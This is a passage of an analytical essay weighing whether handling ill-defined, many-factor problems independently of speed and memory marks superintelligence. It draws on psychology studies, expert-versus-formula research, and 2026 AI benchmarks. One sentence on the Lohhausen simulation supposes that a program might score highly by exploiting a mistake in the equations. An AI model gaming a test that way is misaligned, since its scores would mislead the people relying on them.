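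Süß and Kretzschmar nevertheless think there isn't enough evidence for a new ability. A person who has it should do well on quite different simulations. In one study, university students ran simulations of a power station, the shirt factory and a high-technology company, and their results on the three correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Known abilities explained almost all of what the three simulations had in common. In a statistical model, general intelligence predicted this common part with an estimated weight of 0.54, reasoning with 0.76 and creativity with 0.25, while perceptual speed and memory contributed nothing. If the three predictors are independent of one another, as such models usually assume, the squares of their weights add up to the share explained, which is about 93 per cent.

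A further problem is that many studies on the other side measured reasoning with only one type of puzzle, such as Raven's matrices. A simulation full of numbers might then seem to measure something new only because the matrices contain no numbers. *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving* (2021) also attributes conflicting results in this field to mismatches between what the tests on each side cover.

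Kyllonen and colleagues take a position between the two. If complex problem solving means doing well on tests like MicroDYN, they would place it within fluid intelligence, next to skills such as working out the rule behind a series of shapes. If it means handling any problem that meets a list of features, fluid intelligence is an important predictor of success but not the same thing. They also looked at 691 occupations in O*NET, the American jobs database, and found a correlation of 0.86 between experts' ratings of how important complex problem solving and fluid intelligence were for each job. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the two are the same ability, because jobs often require different abilities together. For example, jobs that need a lot of writing often need a lot of arithmetic too.

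Greiff and colleagues started a related argument in 2015 by claiming that short tests were a more valid measure than the shirt factory. Funke, Fischer and Holt replied in *When Less Is Less* (2017) that solving several simple problems isn't the same as solving a complex one. Kretzschmar argued in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough* (2017) that the study's design couldn't show which test was more valid. One problem was that Greiff and colleagues had predicted school grades from what people learned about the tiny systems, but from how much money they made in the factory. Greiff and colleagues defended the study in *Sometimes More is Too Much* (2017), but comparing learning with profits does seem to put the factory test at an unfair disadvantage.

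On balance, success at these tasks seems to depend mostly on reasoning and knowledge, and perhaps slightly on something else. This doesn't refute the proposed criterion, because the ability to solve multi-factor problems has to be real and important but doesn't have to be new. It does make the criterion less distinctive. If the ability is mostly reasoning and knowledge, a far better reasoner with far more knowledge might already qualify as superintelligent.

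### What speed and memory contribute

The proposal says that speed and memory don't count, and Süß and Kretzschmar's two studies come close to testing this in people. In the first, 137 secondary-school students in Berlin ran the shirt factory twice. In the second, 152 university students in Magdeburg managed five forests for 50 simulated months, in a system with 85 variables. The forestry simulation used invented names for its trees and pests so that knowing about real forests wouldn't help. The correlations with success were:

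| What the researchers measured | Shirt factory | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at simple tasks | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Memory for lists and arrangements | −0.03 | – |
| Working memory | – | 0.32 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge of economics or forestry | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge of the simulated system | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At first sight, these results are the best evidence so far for the proposal. People who did simple tasks quickly, or who remembered lists well a few minutes after learning them, had little or no advantage in the factory. In the forests, speed was no longer linked to performance once the researchers took reasoning into account.

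But in the forest study, working memory predicted performance about as well as reasoning did, and neither predicted much that the other didn't, so we can't separate their effects. The strongest predictor in both studies was knowledge of the particular system, which is information stored in long-term memory. In the forest study, the researchers tested this knowledge only afterwards, and people may have learned more because they were doing well. In the factory study, they tested it beforehand, and reasoning seemed to help mainly because better reasoners knew more about the factory by the time they took charge.

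The results support excluding one kind of memory, the capacity to memorize lists, from the criterion, but they also show that what people already know matters a good deal. A criterion that ignored knowledge would leave out the best predictor of success in the tasks it is meant to cover.

The finding about speed is also limited in scope. The simulated factory paused for each decision, and Süß and Kretzschmar expect speed to matter in simulations that run in real time, such as fighting a fire. More importantly, the students' speeds differed only by ordinary human amounts, so we can't infer from the correlations what a millionfold difference would do.

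Another experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar describe suggests that how people learn matters as well as how much. Some participants explored a simulated system with a specific goal, and others explored it freely. Both groups later reached that goal equally well, but the free explorers did better on a new one, apparently because they had learned how the system worked and not just what to do. A good test for superintelligence would therefore change the goal halfway through.

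### The price of a clear score

Süß and Kretzschmar explain why it is hard to make a problem realistic and also measure performance well. Real mayors have several vague goals. If the experimenters leave the goals vague, a participant may pursue something that the score doesn't reward. For example, a manager who cares about the workers might raise wages and end the year with less money than a rival who didn't. If the experimenters announce that only money counts, they can compare everyone's results, but the problem is no longer ill-defined in the proposal's sense.

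The large simulations also lack a known best solution. Researchers can still rank two managers of the same factory by which one ends up richer, but, as with plans for an epidemic, nobody can say how close the better one came to the best possible result.

Studies that give AI models systems to control seem to come mostly from engineering, not from the psychologists' tests. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) tested six language models on designing controllers, which are rules for steering a machine automatically. The 132 configurations of moving systems differed in, among other things, how many independent ways the system could move and how strongly its parts affected one another. The researchers found that the gap between a GPT model and a Qwen model came mainly from how well each applied knowledge of control design, such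 as choosing how strongly the controller should react. Knowledge mattered in the shirt factory too. But designing a controller is a specialised engineering task, and doing it well is little evidence of an ability to govern Lohhausen.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that language models could find ways to control a system even with incomplete information about it, if they reason soundly and understand what their actions do. Controlling a system under those conditions would be closer to the mayor's problem.

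Researchers disagree somewhat about what should count as success. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a convincing explanation, or a correct answer reached by chance, as solving a complex problem. It requires the solver to keep the whole sequence of steps within the problem's constraints, even when the solver's observations are partial or misleading. People can apparently do this without being able to explain it. Dörner and Funke mention experiments with a simulated sugar factory in which the people who controlled it best didn't need explicit knowledge of how it worked. Funke (2004), in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, gives a simpler interpretation, that good controllers keep the factory near its target and so rarely see how it behaves in other states.

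Lohhausen would in some ways be a better test for a machine than it was for students. An experimenter can erase what a program learned in its first term as mayor, restart it from the same position, and repeat this a thousand times, so luck would largely average out. But the simulation is only a theory of how a town works, and Süß and Kretzschmar acknowledge that psychologists often built such models without validating them properly. A very high score could therefore mean either that the program had found an excellent way to govern or that it had exploited a mistake in the equations.

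## Comparisons of expert judgement with formulas and single-purpose systems

For almost a century, researchers have compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether a student will pass the first year or a released prisoner will break parole. Lohhausen allows no such check, because nobody knows the best way to run it. A formula can do only the job it was designed for, so if it combines many factors better than an expert does, combining many factors well can't be sufficient for superintelligence.

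The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In the clinical method, a person considers the evidence and forms an overall judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk applies a fixed formula to the evidence. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Meehl was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness.

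One of the studies followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors had the same two numbers, as well as other test results, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Even with the extra information, the counsellors did not predict better than the clerk. For the women, the clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.70 and the counsellors' at 0.69. For the men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35.

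Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), had already described the same studies, which contain 617 comparisons. They counted a study as favouring the formula or the experts if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the experts.

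The experts tied with the formula in many of the studies, but in most of the studies they had more information than the formula, and they never had less. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

### Adding up with equal weights

Many of these formulas are weighted sums. The weights usually come from regression, which picks those that would have best predicted past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that much cruder weights, including equal ones, often work too.

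Suppose a psychology department has one place left and two applicants. Their scores are in different units, so the first step is to standardize each score by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. The test scores and grades below are from an example by Dawes, and the other numbers are invented.

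| | Average | Standard deviation | Applicant A | A standardized | Applicant B | B standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | 650 | 100 | 750 | +1.0 | 680 | +0.3 |
| College grades (out of 4) | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | −1.0 | 3.7 | +1.0 |
| Selectivity of college (out of 10) | 5 | 2 | 6 | +0.5 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | +0.5 | | +1.3 |

The formula ranks B higher. An experienced professor reading the two files might well prefer A, because both applicants' grades look good but A has an impressive test score and went to a more selective college. The professor would be overlooking how little grades vary among applicants. B's 0.4-point lead in grades is two standard deviations, while A's 70-point lead on the test is less than one. B stays ahead even if the test or the college counts double, so the exact weights don't matter much here.

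Of course B might drop out and A might have won a Nobel Prize. A formula has to prove itself over many applicants, and Dawes gives correlations between predictions and outcomes for several groups:

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
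| The same grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The regression figures come from testing the weights on cases that hadn't been used to choose them. The random formulas had random weights with the right signs, so a better test score always helped an applicant. These formulas still did better than the average judge.

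The bottom row is the weakest evidence for formulas. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. A correlation from 23 people is so imprecise that the committee may have done about as well as equal weights.

Whether equal weights beat regression depends largely on how much data there is. Dawes suggests that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per factor before its weights are better than equal ones. Regression did better with 861 patients and 11 factors (78 patients per factor), while equal weights did better with 90 Illinois students and 10 factors (nine students per factor).

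### Why a good formula is not enough

Combining many factors far better than people do is not enough for superintelligence, because some formulas do this and none of them is superintelligent. The philosophers Bishop and Trout say that "a smart 8-year-old" could work out the answer using some of the formulas that beat experts.

Some individual gaps are much larger than the average advantage of 10 per cent, which a defender could fairly say isn't "far better". Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which a scale with 30 factors predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Their figures imply that the scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 per cent. The staff also helped to judge the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists look better than they were.

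The best solution to a problem with many factors may also use very few of them. In a study that Dawes cites, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80 per cent correctly. The loan officers used more factors and did worse, so success at a problem with many factors doesn't show that the solver handled many of them.

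This is enough to reject the reading that superintelligence only requires handling many factors. The reading that it also requires handling interactions between those factors is harder to test with these studies. Grove and Meehl found that, with one unusually large study left out, formulas that allowed for interactions were only about two percentage points more accurate, relative to the experts, than formulas that didn't.

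Adding up the factors can also predict well even when they all interact. Dawes describes an experiment in which people estimated the values of ellipses. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i is size, j is elongation and k is greyness. Every term in that formula is an interaction, yet the sum of the three features correlated with the true values at 0.97. People's estimates correlated at 0.84 on average, although they were told the right answer after every attempt.

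To see why, suppose each feature is equally likely to have any whole value from 1 to 5, independently of the others. The average is 3, so we can write i = 3 + a, j = 3 + b and k = 3 + c, where a, b and c are the differences from average. Then

ij + jk + ik = 27 + 6(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac).

The middle part is a plain sum and accounts for 216/228, or about 95 per cent, of the variation. The square root of that is 0.97, the correlation in the experiment. The interactions are real, but a sum captures most of their effect.

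Adding works here because a higher value on one feature raises the total whatever the values of the others. It fails when one feature reverses the effect of another. For example, wind from the sea often warms a coast in winter and cools it in summer, so no fixed weight for sea wind can be right in both seasons.

### Weather and proteins

Weather forecasting involves many interactions like this. The traditional method uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics on a grid covering the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from decades of data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

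Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes less than a minute to produce a ten-day global forecast of hundreds of weather variables. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report in *DeepMinds GraphCast slår världens bästa väderprognossystem* that GraphCast was more accurate than the best conventional system of its type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* that the company's later GenCast beat the leading European system for forecasting a range of possible outcomes on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. DeepMind's researchers carried out both comparisons.

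Some outside evidence comes from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, describes an analysis of 13 storms by Brian McNoldy, a climate scientist at the University of Miami. A DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. The DeepMind model also did better than the official forecasts, which human forecasters issue. The figures were preliminary and left out the leading European physics model.

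The physics models still have an important advantage in forecasting record-breaking weather. Lee describes a 2026 paper in *Science Advances* which found that a European physics model consistently beat GraphCast and two other AI models on record heat, cold and wind. This is not very surprising, since a record by definition falls outside the range of past data from the same place.

AI weather models show that a good method can matter more than raw computing power, at least when making a forecast, but they're a poor example of success without speed or memory. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that an AI model from the American weather agency NOAA uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physics model it supplements. However, an official at the agency says that these savings don't include the energy-intensive training,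 and he attributes much of the AI models' skill to their training data, which came mostly from the older physics-based systems. The method therefore depends on a great deal of earlier computing and a very large archive.

Protein-structure prediction is the other standard example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Whether a bend in one part of the chain is stable depends on which distant parts it brings together. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible shapes, far too many to try. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded 90 as roughly comparable to a laboratory measurement. No biochemist can come close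 to this accuracy by studying the sequence.

The weather and protein models are better counterexamples than the laptop that could solve a twenty-factor cake problem, because they learned the relevant interactions from data, while the laptop needed someone to supply the method. Yet a model that predicts where a hurricane will land can't decide whom to evacuate, and AlphaFold can't forecast rain. If superintelligence requires surpassing people in nearly every domain, neither system comes close, so handling many interacting factors isn't sufficient either.

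The defender could call these systems superintelligent within their own domains, as *AI as IA* does with Deep Blue. But then a calculator would also qualify, and the proposal starts from the premise that calculators are not superintelligent. Multiplication involves interaction because the effect of changing one number depends on the others. Adding one to the 7 in 7 × 8, for example, raises the product by 8. A calculator that multiplies twenty numbers therefore handles interactions among all twenty. The defender could instead require success at many different kinds of problem, but that would exclude these systems for their narrowness rather than for the number of factors they handle.

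### Who chose the variables and the goal

The defender's best reply is that people did the hard part, leaving the formula only a sum to calculate. In the parole studies, experts decided which facts about a prisoner were worth recording. People also chose to predict parole violations and to count a correct prediction as success.

Dawes thinks that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it, and Kuncel (2013) finds the same pattern in earlier reviews. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

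Dawes similarly says that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than an ordinary expert, but knows which ones to look at. So if superintelligence is mainly the ability to see what is relevant, a formula is not a counterexample when someone else has chosen the relevant factors for it.

Meehl's book also has an example that helps the defender. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. A sensible person abandons the formula, though nobody had listed broken legs as a factor. Meehl, who was also a psychotherapist, thought that clinicians have some abilities of their own, but that these don't show in straightforward prediction. In practice, people seem to override formulas too often. Pollock's extracts include a study of college grades in which counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended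 to make it less accurate by adjusting it, though this result was only borderline significant.

The reply is weaker when software chooses the variables. Even an ordinary statistics program can start with hundreds of facts about each prisoner and keep the twenty that predict best, although somebody still has to record them all. Weather forecasting now provides a more impressive case. Forecasters normally begin by combining readings from satellites, aircraft and weather stations with a recent forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes an AI system that skips this step and produces forecasts directly from the observations, so it has to learn for itself which combinations of readings matter.

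People still chose where to put the weather stations and what the satellites measure, but human experts also rely on other people's choices. A doctor learns from teachers and textbooks which symptoms to look for, and uses a thermometer that somebody else invented. If relying on other people's variables disqualified a solver, it would disqualify nearly every doctor. So the choice of variables gives the defender only a weak argument, particularly as software makes more of those choices.

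A system can score well on the chosen measures and still not meet the goal. GraphCast did better on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, but it could still be the wrong system to rely on in a record heatwave. A weather service has to decide whether to care more about ordinary days or about the few that kill people. That is a question of priorities rather than atmospheric science, and none of these systems was designed to answer it. By relying on this point, the defender has moved to the third reading of the proposal, which requires ill-defined problems. On that reading, the numbers of factors and interactions matter little.

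In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with one more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullet would cause worse injuries, and both sides brought in ballistics experts to defend their choice. As Dawes tells it, two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, resolved the dispute by first asking the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The three criteria were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

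The final calculation in the Denver case was simple arithmetic. The clever part was seeing that people who argued about bullets disagreed about aims, and that the ballistics experts had no special authority on the aims. A machine that regularly did this much better than people would have a stronger claim to superintelligence than any weather model. Still, the Denver case was unusually easy. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some alternative on stopping power or harm and no better on the other. Any reasonable weights would have led to one of those eight. The choice of a plan for an epidemic would depend much more on the weights.

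Dawes also considers a department that wants to admit students who will eventually achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which would take at least 20 years to observe. He suggests adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation anyway, since all three are probably positively related to it. That may well be sensible advice, but without a measured outcome, nobody can calculate how well the formula's or the admissions committee's predictions correlate with it, so the evidence that formulas beat experts doesn't extend to this case.

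## Tests of AI systems on well-defined and open-ended problems

A general-purpose language model will attempt almost any problem a person can describe in words, whereas a weather model can attempt only the problems it was built for. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested general-purpose models on mathematics problems with exact answers, games whose rules the player has to discover, and research questions with no answer key. If ill-defined problems require an ability that speed and memory can't provide, the models should do worse as the problems get vaguer, and more computing time should help less.

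### Mathematics with a definite check

FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it, existing models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, now the hardest part of the collection. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of the problems. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can do something people can't, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers.

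Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test without this limitation. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those on the main public list were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem and up to 72 hours of working time.

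GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. This result may understate the models' mathematical ability, because every proof had to be written in Lean. Another OpenAI model's proof settling a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the prose version could cite. Progress since then has been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

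One of the problems asks how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each. The problem has been unsolved since 1950, although the goal and the test of success are clear and there is no obvious set of factors to count. A problem can therefore be extremely hard for people without being ill-defined or having many factors in any useful sense. The third reading of the proposal requires ill-defined problems, so under that reading, solving all 68 problems in the benchmark would not count towards superintelligence.

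### Games whose goal the player has to find

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to leave more for the player to work out. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button and can click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A player might press a key, see a square move, find that some lines block it, and discover only by accident that the level ends when the square reaches a matching shape. Each game has several rules, and later levels combine ones the player learned earlier.

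Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people finished each one. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it.

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

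score = (human actions / model's actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and a model that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

This formula counts only actions in the game, so time spent thinking does not affect the score. A model that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that moves at once, if they make the same moves. Random play almost never succeeds, because the designers rejected levels that it solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. The score therefore rewards learning from little experience. A model is penalised for using its speed to try everything, but it can use that speed to think as much as it likes between moves.

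When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline figures for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference between them isn't progress over time. It comes mainly from the "harness", the program that connects the model to the game and determines what the model retains from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and it compresses long conversations instead of losing them. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

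| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

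This comes close to the best test of the proposal, which would change only memory. The model, the games and the rules to discover were the same, and better memory raised the score by more than 35 percentage points at every setting. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the better memory of the Provider Adapter also let it finish about 3.7 times faster and use about half as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

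A defender of the proposal can fairly reply that human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Standard harness takes away something every person has. On this view, the experiment shows that a solver needs ordinary memory, which few people would deny, not that an enormous memory makes it superintelligent. I think this reply is right, but accepting it means dropping the claim that memory doesn't count.

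With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It seems to have done this partly by methods people use. It invented a shorthand for its notes, much as people group digits or letters into chunks. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Unlike the clerk with the chess program, Astra devised its procedures as well as following them, although only in very small game worlds.

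ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The closed-ended goals also matter for the third reading. The player doesn't know the goal of an ARC game, but the goal exists, and the program ends the level when the player reaches it. A player can find such a goal by exploring, but an epidemic planner couldn't learn that way how many months of schooling a life is worth.

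### Research questions without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through many steps without supervision, on questions that had no stored answer or winning state. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model have changed. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work.

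Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the researchers gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

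The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

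Two papers are a small sample, and a system that succeeded half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time, though the low grades make a near miss unlikely. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team already considered runaway AI self-improvement unlikely. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but they didn't test Astra.

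A more recent test had similar results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their coding continued to improve quickly.

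The scores alone can't show how much of the models' trouble comes from the vagueness of the problems, because the tests also differ in difficulty, budget and which models took part. Astra solved only two of 68 Erdős problems, even though these are well-defined, and agents solved neither of the two research questions.

### Why a longer task is not a vaguer one

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. We can write such a curve as

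chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Suppose h is 4 hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

This formula describes a task only by how long it takes a person. Counting a box of peas can take longer than solving the four-factor cake problem, even though it is much easier. Systems with longer horizons may well be able to handle more interacting factors, but the measure doesn't show that they can.

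The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by subject. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive poorly. Estimates for the best models are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

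METR's researchers examined something closer to vagueness in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Two contractors and a researcher labelled tasks for "messiness", a set of features that the researchers expected to make work harder for models. Models tended to fail at long, messy tasks and succeed at short, tidy ones. However, messier tasks were usually longer, and very few were short and messy, so it's hard to tell whether length or messiness caused the failures. The researchers also say they chose the features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, which would exaggerate the effect.

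The most informative tasks would be short and messy, such as deciding whether to tell a dying friend a painful truth. METR's original tasks couldn't include a decision like that because a program had to score every task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of other ways these tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes.

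Paid work has all of these complications. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that it succeeds only at much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted. This is useful evidence because nobody designed the work as a test. But people choose which jobs to give AI, and if they give harder jobs to better models, the success rate will rise slowly even as the models improve.

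None of these tests changes the vagueness of the goal and nothing else:

| Test | Who or what judged success | What makes some tasks harder than others |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | A program | The mathematics, with no count of factors |
| Erdős problems | A proof checker | The mathematics; all 68 are hard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The game itself | More rules to combine at later levels |
| METR's original tasks | A program | Length, and messiness along with it |
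| Research questions | The authors of the human papers | Nothing systematic, with only two questions |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to varying the number of interactions between rules, but its designers didn't count those interactions. A level with more rules to combine may also need a longer plan.

### What extra computing time buys

A model given more computing time completes more steps before it answers, as a faster model would within the original deadline. If the extra steps raise its score, speed contributes to the quality of the solution.

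*ARC-AGI-3* discusses an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from a few examples. For years, developers gave models more stored knowledge by training them on more text, but the models still did badly on these puzzles. Scores rose when models began to work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the claim that memory isn't enough, but the improvement came from a method together with the computing steps to use it. In the later games, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum increased its Standard score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. The maximum setting also cost less, presumably because a model that thinks before it moves wastes fewer turns.

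The Erdős problems show what larger budgets do when nobody knows the answer. After the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000, Epoch made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
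| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than the original limit of $300, so the same model would not have finished those proofs within that limit. More computing time therefore produced better solutions, and solutions that no person had found. But the return was poor, because the attempts cost more than $220,000 altogether, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions.

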